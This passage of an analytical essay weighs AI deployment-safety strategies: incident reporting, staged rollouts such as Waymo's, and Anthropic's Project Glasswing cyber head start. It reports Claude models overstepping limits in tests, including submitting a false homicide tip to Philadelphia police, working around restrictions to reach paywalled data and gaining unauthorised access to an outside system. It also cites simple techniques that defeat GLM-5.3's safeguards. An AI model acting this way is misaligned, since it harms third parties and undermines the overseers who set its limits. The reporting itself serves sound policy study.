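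where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving that answer. Discarded answers contribute nothing, so the result is the same as training on the kept ones alone. In the experiment, a program kept the answers that were correct. Real users might keep the ones that flatter them, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that this hidden reward could work against a developer's safety training. Whether it does so in practice is still an open question, since they tested puzzles and not conversations.

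OpenAI could protect the plan by delaying each release until the lessons from the last one are available. Lehane moves in this direction when he writes that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". The safeguards he lists, such as monitoring and an alignment test before wider internal use, mostly concern how models behave inside OpenAI. A rule that also protected the hospital's patients would have to account for how many hospitals had stopped checking the current model, which official surveys don't yet measure.

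## Learning from incidents

Iterative deployment requires a company to apply the lessons of one model to its next. Learning from incidents also requires the lessons to reach other companies and their customers. After a system fails, someone has to notice, investigators have to trace the cause and report it, and everyone who runs a similar system has to change what they do before a worse failure happens.

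At the hypothetical hospital group, a patient with chest pain waits too long. Other hospitals can learn from the delay only if a nurse suspects the triage assistant instead of just blaming a busy night. The supplier then has to find out which version of the model ranked the patient and what notes it had, and warn the other hospitals, which have to act on the warning.

### Why this works in aviation

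People who favour this plan usually have aviation in mind. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) explains that pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report their own near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System without fear of discipline, except for gross negligence. NASA runs the system and can't take away a pilot's licence. The industry can therefore learn from mistakes that hurt nobody.

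After a plane crash, investigators usually have a record of the flight's last minutes and of what the crew said. US investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which neither flies aircraft nor regulates the airlines. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

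The findings then need to reach only a few organizations. A handful of manufacturers build nearly all large airliners, every aircraft has a known operator, and the authorities can ground all aircraft of one type.

Aviation's system for learning from incidents can still be too slow. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Within ten days the US regulator warned airlines that a faulty sensor could make the plane push its own nose down, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying. A second one crashed in Ethiopia 132 days after the first, killing 157 people, and within days authorities around the world grounded the plane. Investigators found the danger quickly, but the regulator's response was too weak. Fewer than 400 of the planes were in service at the time, while an AI supplier can send a faulty model to more hospitals than that in one night.

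### How AI compares

AI also has few manufacturers, at least of the most capable models, and they can correct the models on their own servers. But many firms build products on those models, so the evidence of problems is scattered. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that cloud providers, partner companies and application developers may hold signs of trouble, and that none of them can see everything. In the chest pain case, the hospital knows what happened to the patient, while the AI company may have only the input text and the resulting ranking.

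AI systems can keep excellent records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says an investigator would want logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. Developers often hold much of this already, but some users don't keep even basic records. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

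The gap is bigger for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses involving AI. AI also has no established counterpart to crash investigators, so the company or agency whose system failed usually investigates itself and decides how much to publish.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic published a set of near misses in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions to reach paywalled data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

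On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking part in an automated test in which it had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a Philadelphia police form saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts, making purchases and entering personal data, but nobody had thought to rule out submitting forms.

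CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police hadn't noticed the tip because it had gone to spam and never reached a detective, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

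An earlier and more serious failure took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and the connection was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three other such incidents but missed this one. The company found it only in August, after collecting more transcripts for a planned independent investigation by METR, an outside group.

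Anthropic had a record of the January incident, but for about seven months nobody knew to look at it. Investigators know which recorder to open after a crash, but when an agent quietly does something wrong, the evidence is among millions of uneventful transcripts. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found nothing else as serious.

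This case supports the plan fairly well. Anthropic disclosed failures that had done little harm, cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and began changing how it trained its models. What anyone else learned is less clear. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred. Another developer can learn from the report that agents may submit forms they shouldn't, but not how often to expect this, and nobody can order that developer to check for the problem.

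### Character.AI and the lawsuits

Connecting a chatbot to a death is much harder than tracing the false tip to Claude, which was easy once someone looked. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the service, and his mother sued the company that October. The company added protections for teenagers, including a separate model, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

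The first lawsuit over a death involving Character.AI came 25 months after launch, and the strictest limit came 13 months after that. In September 2025, another family sued over a 13-year-old girl who had died in November 2023, three months before the Florida boy in the first lawsuit. Her death had been missing from the public record of Character.AI's harms for almost two years.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases. The settlements gave other chatbot companies a strong reason to be careful, but no jury decided what had caused the deaths, so there were no findings about which features were dangerous. Aviation investigators try to avoid this problem by keeping their work separate from questions of blame, and *Beyond Training* recommends that AI do the same. But in this case the harm came to light mostly through the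 lawsuits. If parents had only been able to file confidential reports, Character.AI might have faced less pressure to change.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The service is to continue under a buyer. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. Those chats are the nearest thing to a flight recorder in any of these deaths, but they also contain many things people would never have told a stranger.

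### Why a crash is easier to attribute

The same difficulty slowed research on social media for years. A car crash happens at one time and place, the wreckage shows roughly what went wrong, and officials can count deaths per mile driven. But the harms that people suspect social media of causing, such as depression and lost sleep, build up over months and have many other causes. A teenager may also spend more time online because she is already depressed, so heavy use and depression could go together even if the apps were harmless. Researchers also depend on the company for records of what she saw.

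When a harm is already common, a product can cause many more cases without anyone detecting its effect. Suppose a million teenagers use an app, 100,000 of them would have become depressed that year anyway, and the app adds another 1,000. A bad economy or a change in diagnosis could easily produce the same 1% rise, so quite possibly nobody can prove that the app caused it. The Janssen vaccine's side effect was so rare and distinctive that six cases were enough to stop the injections, but the app in this example harms more than 150 times as many people.

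Some of the better evidence on social media exists because Facebook spread slowly at first, opening to American colleges a few at a time from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), published 18 years after Facebook's launch, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. They found that mental health worsened when Facebook arrived. They could not have made this comparison if every college had got Facebook on the same day.

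Fast adoption therefore leaves less time to study a gradual harm, and it can also remove the unexposed people whom researchers need for comparison. Sidhu and colleagues add that developers may be unable to detect diffuse harms themselves and so have to rely on reports from the people affected, who may not realise anything is wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school for girls in Minab, a city in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The harm was obvious at once, but its cause was disputed.

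American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps people plan strikes, to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly included Claude, according to the AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page.

Press reports citing US officials blamed the deadly strike on a school in Iran on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a different account. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers working from old information had little reason to doubt that it was a military target.

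These accounts conflict less than the headline suggests. People may have made the mistake, and the software may have helped them act on it before anyone compared the pictures. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

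Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting the blame. Boeing, by contrast, would know whether one of its aircraft had been involved in a crash.

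An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 26 November, 271 days after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Outlook India reported in September that the investigation blamed both outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting, but outsiders can't judge how much each contributed without seeing the evidence.

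By the end of the war's first month, 13,000 targets had been struck, about 12,000 of them after the first day. The military may have fixed its procedures privately in the meantime, but other armed forces buying similar software have no official account to learn from.

### What companies must report

Lawmakers have started to require incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues set out the European and American definitions of "incident", which are narrower than the word's ordinary meaning.

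| Law | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from losing control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in ways that make catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
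| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours, according to the governor's announcement |

Article 73 covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The American laws target developers of the most advanced models. California's clause on deception, which New York copied, comes closest of these rules to covering a near miss, because it can apply before anyone is hurt.

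None of the cases above clearly had to be reported under these rules. The false tip injured nobody. A companion chatbot is not obviously a high-risk system in Europe, and a single suicide falls far short of California's definition of a catastrophe. The EU's Act exempts military systems.

The deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident, so a 15-day limit would not have shortened the seven months in which Anthropic didn't know what its model had done in January. For gradual harms, a deadline might never apply, because a company can honestly say it has found no link between its product and a user's depression.

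### What the databases hold

Public databases draw on more sources. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near harms from anyone, and the OECD's monitor gathers cases from the news. Both are good records of failures that journalists have noticed, and a developer planning a triage assistant could find useful warnings in them. They can't include what nobody has made public, such as a hospital's quiet decision to stop using a tool. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) adds that reporting to such databases is voluntary and that the databases use different definitions.

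The AI Incident Database and the OECD both have entries on Minab, but they describe the cause differently. The AI Incident Database calls the targeting system "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an AI-generated entry that doesn't represent the organisation's official view, describes the system as contributing "directly" to the strike. Both entries rely on press reports, so neither can establish the cause, which the Pentagon hasn't explained.

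Counting the entries can also be misleading. If the triage assistant makes the same mistake in 1,000 hospitals, it is unclear whether to count one incident or 1,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. The databases also don't record how much people use each system, so a rise in incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that more reporters are writing about it.

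### More warnings, and less time to use them

Fast adoption does help this plan somewhat, because heavy use exposes faults sooner and many early failures are harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which "went off the rails" in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. Millions of curious users found the problem while the stakes were low, and within about ten days of the February 2023 launch, Microsoft had limited conversations to five turns.

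The lesson didn't spread very well between companies. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This fault and the earlier one may have had different technical causes, but the industry had known for two and a half years that long conversations needed testing.

Whether more warnings help depends on how quickly people can use them. Suppose a fraction $q$ of failures are severe and the rest are mild warnings. If failures are independent, the average number of warnings before the first severe failure is

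$$\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which doesn't depend on how fast people adopt the system. If one failure in 300 is severe, people get 299 warnings on average. With one failure a day, those warnings are spread over about ten months, and an investigation that begins with the first and takes 90 days has a 74% chance of finishing before anything severe happens. With 1,000 failures a day, the warnings last about seven hours. By the time the same investigation ends, there have been around 300 severe failures.

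Investigators wouldn't have to study all 90,000 failures separately, since many would share a cause. AI could greatly shorten the search by helping to sort them, as Claude did when it reviewed Anthropic's transcripts. It would do less to speed up interviews with nurses, arguments over who was responsible, or changes to each hospital's procedures. If the number of investigators is fixed, more distinct faults mean either less time on each or a growing backlog. Investigators would be wise to start with the faults that could do the most damage, though these can be hard to identify when the first case is mild.

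The calculation also makes the plan look better than it is because it treats failures as independent. If hospitals share a model, the first severe failure may affect many of them on the same day, and a milder one may not come first. Waiting for a full explanation before acting would then be a mistake. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX long before investigators had finished examining the second crash, and US airlines flew other aircraft for the 20 months it was out of service. A hospital group could likewise switch off its triage assistant before the failure was fully explained, provided it still had nurses who could rank patients by urgency in a full waiting room.

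## Staged rollouts and early access for defenders

In a staged rollout, a company opens a system to users in steps and can stop between them. The usual reason is to make the system easier to switch off if something goes wrong early, and to limit how many people are affected. For example, a hospital group can switch off a faulty triage assistant fairly easily if only one of its eight departments uses it.

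Some companies release models in stages to give defenders a head start. A model that is good at finding security holes in software can help both the software's maintainers and criminals. Its developer may therefore give it to the maintainers first, so that they can close the holes before attackers get a similar model. Slow adoption helps when the aim is to limit exposure, but defenders benefit from a head start only if they adopt the model quickly.

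### Waymo's expansion, one kind of road at a time

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began as a Google project in 2009. For years its cars carried employees who could take the wheel. Selected members of the public around Phoenix began riding in 2017, and from October 2020 anyone in part of that area could hail a driverless car. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and its Los Angeles service that November. It tried driverless freeway trips with employees before offering them to the public in November 2025.

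Waymo's slow rollout limited how many cars had an early software flaw. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup at an odd angle. A Waymo car misjudged which way the pickup would move and hit it, and a second Waymo car did the same a few minutes later. All the cars ran the same software, so any of them could have made this mistake, but the recall covered only 444 cars, and Waymo had updated them all by mid-January.

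On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

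Waymo could stop freeway trips because it owns the cars. It controls their software, knows where each one is, and doesn't need a customer's permission to keep it off a freeway. If it had sold the cars, it would have had to reach thousands of owners, some of whom would have ignored it. Riders could also manage without freeway trips, since most could take a slower route or another taxi. And because Waymo had added freeways as a separate stage, it could remove them and keep the rest of the service running.

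The same control helps with recalls. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by 30 November Waymo had issued two more, one of which still had no fix. While an operator works on a fix, it can often keep its cars away from the conditions that cause the problem, whereas most private owners would probably keep driving.

There is a good argument that Waymo should expand faster. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds as the service grows, every ride that Waymo delays leaves someone in a more dangerous car. But the cars presumably drove most of those miles on city streets, so the record is much weaker evidence about freeways. It is also too short to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. American traffic causes roughly one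 death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only three or four over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

Even Waymo's cars can't always stop without causing trouble. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars halted at junctions and blocked the road. If a city relied on these cars for most of its journeys, a sudden pause would be much worse.

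### How long a stage has to last

A software company can stage a rollout by opening a new model to a small share of its users. How much this helps depends on whether the stage lasts long enough to reveal a fault. In the earlier example, a fault harms someone in one use in a million, investigators recognise it after ten cases, and the supplier repairs it 30 days later. With 100 million uses a day from the start, the fault harms about 3,010 people before the repair.

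Suppose the company opens the model to 1% of users first. The fault now harms one person a day, so investigators recognise it on day ten. It harms another 30 people during the repair, for a total of 40 instead of 3,010.

If the company instead opens the model to everyone after seven days, the fault will have harmed only seven people by then, too few for anyone to recognise it. The next three cases come within 43 minutes, and 3,000 more follow during the repair. The total is again 3,010, so shortening the stage from ten days to seven removes all of its protection.

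The company can't know in advance that it will need ten days. After a week, the rollout looks like a success, and rivals may be about to launch something similar. Waymo has to expand fairly slowly because it must buy cars and prepare for each new city, but a software company can go from 1% of users to all of them by changing a setting.

Some faults take longer to appear than a stage can reasonably last. If nurses lose their triage skills over two years, a one-month trial won't reveal it. The early users also need to resemble the later ones, because a department that mostly treats children won't find out that the assistant underrates chest pain in older women. Someone also has to interpret the results correctly, which OpenAI failed to do when its test users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

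### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 over mostly hypothetical misuse, but Anthropic cited actual flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave defenders access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

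Fifty or so organisations can protect many others. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix also protects hospitals outside Glasswing that install it. Choosing the maintainers of widely used software was therefore a sensible way to get broad protection from a small first stage.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update on the project. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its main systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The 10,000 figure does not show how many of the flaws had been fixed.

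Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published repair figures for them.

| Step in the open-source scan, by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that list that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that people confirmed as this severe | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

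(The 530 include some that Anthropic passed on without checking, at the maintainers' request.)

The model was right often enough to be useful. People who assessed its findings judged 91% of them to be real flaws, though only 62% were as severe as it had estimated. But maintainers had patched just 14% of the severe flaws reported to them, partly because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic had probably also missed some unannounced fixes.

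A lack of people caused the rest of the shortfall. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That is quick for a single flaw, but too slow when a small team receives twenty.

Companies that fixed their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic sold publicly. They didn't have to convince someone else that a flaw was real or wait for that person to have time to fix it.

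### From fifty organisations to general access

Every additional organisation with access to Mythos Preview could misuse the model or let it leak, which is a reason to keep the group small. But a smaller group means that fewer defenders can use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic widened the group fairly quickly. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. The first two hundred organisations are at most 0.2% of that number, but they maintain software that many of the others use.

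General release had to wait for safeguards. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, could reliably prevent misuse of models this capable. Misuse is hard to prevent because a maintainer looking for a flaw to fix may ask for the same thing as a criminal looking for one to exploit, so a filter strict enough to stop the criminal will also obstruct the maintainer.

Anthropic responded by splitting access. The models it sells to the public block some requests for security work. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer of these automatic blocks. All three levels cover the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and the Glasswing members are moving to one of these levels. The temporary head start for defenders has become a lasting difference between what vetted defenders and the public can do with these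 models.

### How long the head start lasted

Waymo decides for itself when to begin its next stage. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but it couldn't stop other companies from building something similar.

At first there seemed to be time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* said OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind. But within weeks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. On AISI's hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reported.

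GPT-5.5 did less damage to the plan to give defenders a head start than it might have, because OpenAI could watch for misuse and cut off accounts. Just Security describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as a parallel programme with the same aim. A rival's model doesn't have to end the head start, as long as the rival also controls who uses it.

Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The lag between these models and the best closed ones is therefore a better measure of how long defenders have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven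 months before it. That gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025.

The lag also depends on the kind of task. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that about two months after Glasswing began, GLM-5.2 scored in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model on narrow tests of spotting flaws. An attacker has to do much more than spot a flaw, which is why AISI's longer tests showed a bigger gap. AISI also warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

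Kimi K3, announced in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not matched it. AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test of 41 known flaws, the leading models turned about 20 into the most serious kind of attack, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

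Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

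Z.ai closed more of the gap in August with GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after that model was announced. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai gave away a model of roughly that level in less than four.

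Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its caution was justified. Other testers also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models but put it further behind. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI is titled *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Depending on which estimate is right, defenders had about five months or slightly longer.

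### Shorter stages, and a weaker model

Z.ai also staged its release, at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. After two weeks of evaluation with those partners, it released the weights to everyone, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a severe flaw from Anthropic's scan. A partner that found a flaw on the first day might therefore have had a patch ready when the weights came out, but its users would still have had to install it.

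Z.ai argued, reasonably, for opening up so that small security teams and open-source developers could have advanced tools without depending on a few companies to admit them, as Baptista and Chen reported. It also promised to audit some open-source projects and give their developers access for defence. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that restrictions kept the best model from defenders just as open models gave attackers something nearly as good. This objection gets stronger as the lag between restricted and open models shrinks. If attackers will have a similar model in five months, a defender who spends four months applying for access gets only a one-month head start.

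But opening a model to everyone removes defenders' head start. A large bank might start using it within days, while a volunteer maintainer might not hear about it for a month, and some attackers will be as quick as the bank. Anthropic's approach left out many defenders, while Z.ai's gave nearly everyone access at once, including attackers.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept more than four fifths of the improvement over it. Moonshot published the weights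 on 4 November.

This kind of limit works better for open models than training them to refuse, because users who have the weights can often train the refusal away. They could presumably also teach the model some of the missing material, though that takes more skill and effort. Judging by these figures, Moonshot delayed attackers a little, but also made the model somewhat less useful to defenders who wanted the same skills.

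### Attacks since September

By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security tests. They ran it on cheap open models, or on closed ones they accessed through illegal resellers. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, at little cost. They were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, although later agents may not be.

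Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many.

Attackers did not need the previously unknown flaws that Glasswing was looking for. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, and patching Windows or Firefox does not prevent that.

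So far this is much less than the disaster some people predicted. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He noted that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little sign that much had changed. He expected more attacks, but saw them as an acceleration of an existing problem.

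Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". He largely stood by his view, but nervously, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw in Firefox, for example, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit a particular website to exploit it.

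Lambert's original argument has a gap. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's partners had been looking for flaws for months, so the model's mild effects don't show what the same ability would have done in April, before that work began. Those effects may have been mild partly because the head start worked.

A month was also a short time to look for harm. The rise that the NCSC described in late November had already begun when Lambert first wrote. Even on 3 November, officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). That may be consistent with the later statement, since the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses. But it could also mean the agency needed two months or more to recognise the rise.

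### Defenders have to be faster than attackers

Most other AI safety plans would benefit if everyone adopted AI slowly, but a head start for defenders only works if defenders adopt it faster than attackers. Maintainers have to use the model at once, fix the flaws it finds and get everyone to install the fixes before attackers get a similar model and learn to use it well.

A rough calculation shows how the plan can fail. Let $N$ be the number of serious flaws the model finds, $c$ the number that maintainers fix each month, and $L$ the length of the head start in months. If maintainers don't finish in time, the number still open when attackers catch up is

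$$U = N - cL.$$

Anthropic estimated in May that its open-source scan had found nearly 3,900 flaws that people would confirm as severe. To fix them all during a five-month head start, maintainers would have to patch 780 a month. They had patched 75 in the six and a half weeks since the launch, or about 50 a month. Anthropic expected that rate to rise. If it rose tenfold, to 500 a month, 1,400 flaws would still be open after five months, or 1,900 if rivals caught up a month sooner. If the model found 6,200 flaws instead of 3,900, the extra 2,300 would also remain open, because maintainers would already be working as fast as they could.

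The formula treats all flaws alike, but a sensible maintainer would fix the worst first. Attackers with a similar model also won't find exactly the same flaws. But an attacker needs only one way in, so fixing most flaws may not protect a particular target.

AI can also help with repairs. By June, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. This was a large improvement on the figures from May. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet mature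 enough to rely on.

A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing one can increase the risk to anyone who is slow to do so. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was, then use it against people who still have the old version. AI makes this comparison quicker. Finding thousands of flaws early is therefore most dangerous for organisations that are slow to update.

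The hypothetical hospital group is probably one of them. Its records system has to work all night, so its technicians test every update on a copy before installing it on a quiet weekend. Their caution is reasonable. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence blamed a November 2026 outage at the US National Security Agency on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. But if the hospital group takes six weeks to install each fix, it loses six weeks of a head start that lasted about five months.

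Defenders' next head start may already have begun. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models solved the hardest simulated attack that AISI had built, even though AISI hadn't planted a flaw in it for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. The hospital could connect fewer systems fairly soon, but to install patches within hours it would have to stop testing updates before they reach its emergency departments, or find a way to test them overnight.

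## Letting regulation catch up

When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, state officials used powers they already had, and riders could take a slower route. Many other uses of AI have no rules of their own yet. Under this plan, lawmakers wait to see which harms are real before writing those rules. This avoids banning useful products over harms that never occur, but it works only if people can still change course once the rules are ready.

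### Knowing too little, then acting too late

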